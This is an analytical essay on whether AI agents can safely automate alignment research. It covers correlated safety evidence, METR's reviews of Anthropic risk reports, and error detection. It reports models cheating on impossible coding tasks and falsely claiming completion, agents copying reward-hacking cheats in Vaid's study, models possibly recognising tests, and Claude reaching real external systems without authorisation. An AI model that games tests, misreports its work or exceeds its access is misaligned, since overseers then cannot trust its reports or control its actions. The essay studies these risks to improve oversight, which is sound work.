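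There is more evidence that current models make mistakes on difficult work than that reviewers miss those mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues cite convincing but false mathematical proofs, agents that oversell unfinished work, and companies' own tests from spring 2026. In those tests, on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of samples. The companies have since replaced both models. Bowkis and colleagues also acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch.

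Experts caught the problems in the two agent-written papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study, but they had already spent a long time on the same questions and knew more than a typical reviewer would. The sign error in OpenAI's mathematical results also came to light within a day, but many people were reading those results closely, and mathematicians agree on what counts as an error. Most internal memos about whether a model has become more honest don't have many close readers or an agreed standard for what counts as an error.

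### Ten studies that share an assumption

An overall safety assessment can also be wrong even when every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a model isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how AI models behave. Someone who treats the papers as independent will be too confident in their combined result.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose each study has an 80% chance of a positive result if the model is safe and a 40% chance if it is not. A positive result then favours "safe" by 2 to 1. If all ten studies are positive and independent, together they favour "safe" by 2^10 to 1, or 1,024 to 1.

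Now suppose all ten studies assume that the model can't tell when it is being tested, and there is a 20% chance that this is false. If it is false, an unsafe model behaves well during the tests, and each study has an 80% chance of a positive result whether or not the model is safe. The chance of ten positive results is then:

- if the model is safe: 0.8^10 = 0.107
- if the model is unsafe: 0.8 × 0.4^10 + 0.2 × 0.8^10 = 0.0216

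The combined odds are 0.107 / 0.0216, or about 5 to 1 in favor of the model being safe. If safe and unsafe were equally likely at the start, the chance that the model is unsafe is now about 17%. Treating the studies as independent would have put that chance at about 0.1%.

| Positive studies | Odds of "safe" if independent | Odds with a 20% chance that the shared assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
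| 3 | 8 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 4.4 to 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |
| 20 | about 1 million to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |

Agents could easily produce another ten studies that rely on the same assumption, but these would barely change the odds. Such studies can't raise the odds above 5 to 1 while the assumption has a 20% chance of being false. Work on the assumption itself would help much more. If researchers could reduce that chance to 10%, the odds would double to about 10 to 1. A single study that doesn't depend on the assumption would have the same effect, even if it favoured "safe" by only 2 to 1.

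The result depends on how badly the studies fail when the assumption is false. If an unsafe model had a 60% chance of passing each study in that case, instead of 80%, ten positive results would still favour "safe" by about 83 to 1. Someone writing a real assessment would have to estimate both this pass rate and the 20%, and there is no clear way to check either.

Some shared assumptions are easy to find, such as when two papers use the same technique. Others are harder to find because they involve a whole group of papers, no two of which seem connected. The connections can also change when a new model can do something earlier models couldn't, because every study that assumed models lacked that ability may fail at once. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from safety engineering, such as diagrams that map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. An agent could instead pick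 out a few key papers for people to study closely, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's judgement of which papers matter.

### METR's reviews of a real assessment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the overall safety of the company's models. The part on misalignment relies on eight main claims, one of which is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected. Anthropic supports that claim with its experience of earlier models and of training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it trained the current models, and tests of their alignment.

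Anthropic lists as one of the assessment's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, more than one of those lines of support could be weaker, since Anthropic presumably learned about its earlier models partly from similar tests. That is an inference from the structure of the argument, but METR (2026) had already raised a related concern in its March review, where it disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how well the alignment tests would detect a problem if models noticed they were being tested.

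METR reviewed the August assessment too. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. But their main reason was that the models' abilities were limited, not that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did.

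The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither, and METR didn't change its conclusions before publication. The review shows that Anthropic's conclusion could be right even though much of the argument for it was weak. Models' limited ability will also stop being a reason for confidence as they improve.

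Better access doesn't necessarily settle such questions, as we would expect of a fuzzy task. METR saw much more of Anthropic's private evidence for its November work on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

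### How mistakes spread between agents

Agents can also come to share a flaw by copying it from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests used to check their code was faulty. Correct code failed it, so agents could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test.

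Bowkis and colleagues include gaming a test among the errors their argument covers. It is not exactly an honest mistake, but it doesn't require a hidden long-term goal.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which showed whether each piece had been accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. All of these agents ran on the same OpenAI model.

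Some agents copied earlier cheats even when the record showed that the cheats had been caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 also cheated, although nearly all the cheats were labeled "rejected". In another experiment, adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that acceptance may act as permission, and that the cheat also gives agents a working method they wouldn't otherwise have had. The second explanation could account for why so many agents copied rejected work.

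Warnings worked better. In teams where one agent cheated, 61 of 80 other agents also cheated when nobody objected. After an honest agent posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, 12 did, and after two such messages, 2 did. But when the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning.

Alignment researchers already use agents that share their work. In Chen and colleagues' study of ten alignment failures, for example, agents posted their results where the others could see them. Suppose ten agents test whether new training has stopped a model from cheating, and one gets a cleaner result by leaving out the attempts that timed out. If its script is accepted and the others reuse the idea, all ten results will have the same flaw but look like independent confirmations.

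It is uncertain how far Vaid's results apply to research. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The AI reviewer could also easily recognise what the agents were copying, so the study is about how bad practice spreads, not how often it goes unnoticed.

Models also differ. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the Opus 5.5 result doesn't establish that one company's models are generally more honest. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were much more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, but the difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

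### Where errors would show themselves

The risk of an unnoticed error depends on whether anything besides a person's judgement would expose it, and how soon. Even technical tasks can go wrong unnoticed, as Anthropic found when it used AI to search its records.

During some cybersecurity tests, Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, so it had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. The search found three incidents, which Anthropic announced in July. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, the company realised that the search had missed a set of transcripts from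 tests that also had internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The original search had left out some transcripts, so carefully rechecking the ones it included would not have revealed the mistake. A person can catch such a gap only by also checking what the AI left out.

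The table compares ten alignment research tasks. Its entries on how errors would appear, how soon, and which checks would help are inferences. The evidence column gives the closest relevant result, which often comes from a different kind of work.

| Task | How an error would appear | How soon | Nearest evidence | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing experiment code | The code crashes, or gives a wrong score that looks plausible | Minutes for a crash, perhaps never for a wrong score | At one software company, the share of changes undone stayed flat as human review fell | Run the code on cases with known answers |
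| Monitoring runs | Logs show failed or missing attempts | Hours, if someone reads the logs | OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of these tasks | Introduce known faults and see whether the agent reports them |
| Reviewing literature | A specialist notices a missing or misdescribed paper | Days to months | In Epoch AI's test, agents' write-ups didn't make clear that their methods already existed | Have a specialist read a random sample of the papers, including rejected ones |
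| Designing evaluations | The model behaves differently in real use | Months, often after release | Chen and colleagues' methods failed to generalise when agents tuned them on one benchmark | Add a hidden test that relies on different assumptions |
| Grading automatically | People who grade the same cases disagree with the AI | Days, if anyone regrades them | Anthropic's AI search missed a set of transcripts | Have people grade a random sample of all cases, not just flagged ones |
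| Interpreting results | A later experiment contradicts the conclusion | Weeks to years | Experts rejected both papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study | Give a second analyst the data before the first one's conclusions |
| Explaining model internals | Changing part of the model doesn't have the predicted effect | Days if someone tests it, otherwise perhaps never | None directly, so this row is entirely inference | Write down predictions before changing the model |
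| Making conceptual arguments | Someone finds a counterexample or a hidden assumption | Unpredictable | Bowkis and colleagues cite convincing but false proofs | Formal proof where possible, otherwise critics with different views |
| Choosing directions | A project fails, but nobody sees what the alternative would have achieved | Months to years, perhaps never | METR saw poor priorities in an open-ended test | Run small trials of some rejected ideas |
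| Assessing overall safety | A model that people judged safe causes harm | After release | Jurkovic and colleagues found Anthropic's evidence inadequate | Outside review of the full evidence and its shared assumptions |

The METR result on choosing directions comes from its June 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5. The model solved some difficult software tasks that had defeated every public model METR had previously tested. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR described the evaluation as preliminary, and Anthropic has since released newer models.

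Designing evaluations and grading the results may carry a more immediate risk than overall safety assessments. An error in an overall assessment could do the most damage, but people still make most of these judgements themselves. Researchers already give agents much of the evaluation work, partly because it produces code and numbers and so looks easy to check. A flaw in a test also affects every experiment that uses it. If agents design a measure of honesty and other agents then look for training methods that improve the score, all their methods could exploit the same flaw.

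The hypothetical researcher whose model cheats on coding problems could face this with her scoring script. An agent could write the script, check that it runs and add dozens of tests. But if the agent has misunderstood what she means by cheating, all of those tests may still pass. She would be more likely to find the problem by reading randomly chosen transcripts, including ones the script marked as honest, before she looks at the scores.

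### Objections and replies

Human researchers make many mistakes that nobody notices. METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", which matters more when fewer than 20 people answer. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters meant to catch dangerous requests. Both mistakes can happen without an AI agent doing difficult research. AI could well reduce such mistakes, since it can recount survey answers or check whether a filter is running without getting bored.

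Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains errors, but they claim that AI errors will be harder to find. So far they support this claim more with reasoning than measurement. Researchers could test it by giving reviewers human-written and AI-written papers with known flaws and comparing how many they catch in each. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use AI to hide errors in a set of papers while another uses AI to look for them. They also suggest having non-experts try different checking methods on tasks that only experts can judge, then using the experts' answers to see which methods worked.

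Another objection is that AI can check research as well as produce it. Chan and colleagues use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets, and point out that automation could narrow it. Agents leave detailed logs, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's. A company can also monitor them continuously, which few human employees would accept. Researchers who spend less time coding could spend more time reviewing. But if they stop working with the code, they may lose the detailed knowledge they need to find mistakes in it.

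AI reviewers have done well at finding some problems. The reviewer in Vaid's experiment rejected almost every cheat, and those in Kirgis and colleagues' study anticipated many of the human experts' objections. In both cases, the difficulty was how the agents responded to the reviews. A person could act on the objections instead, if she has time to read them and can tell which are serious.

AI checks also add less than they seem to when the checkers are similar. If one checker catches 90% of errors, a second that independently catches 90% would leave only 1% unnoticed, but a second copy of the same model might miss the same errors and leave 10%. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which could help find gaps in the reasoning. But if Claude shares a mistaken assumption with the models being assessed or with the AI that helped produce the evidence, its agreement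 provides little extra reassurance.

Researchers hope to get around these limits with scalable oversight, which breaks a difficult judgement into smaller ones that people can check. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that current versions are sufficient. Some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another. Combining the answers also brings back the problem of shared assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues still consider the approach useful if each small question is easier than the original. Another option is to train agents on easier tasks, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope they also become better at designing new tests. But these agents would also learn from the flaws in the existing tests.

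The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* that people can evaluate experimental alignment work in familiar ways because it resembles ordinary science, but that work nobody can test or formally check may be much harder to evaluate. He writes in the subtitle of his own copy of the essay that "we have a real shot" at automating alignment research safely, though there are many ways to fail.

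Carlsmith's distinction fits the results of the agent tests, where agents did best when people had already chosen good measures of success. It also suggests that agents could start with experiments, including experiments on how to evaluate less testable work. Some conceptual work, such as a formal proof, is also easy to check because a computer can verify it.

Bowkis and colleagues would reply that even experiments, such as those in automated red teaming, depend on many small judgements. A verified proof also depends on judgement, since people still have to decide whether a real model meets the proof's assumptions.

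A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* thinks capabilities research might be inherently easier to automate than alignment research, however much effort people put into automating alignment. This is because companies can eventually judge capabilities research by objective results such as revenue, and can usually try again after a failure. Nobody has shown that this is true, and it matters less for work with quick and reliable tests.
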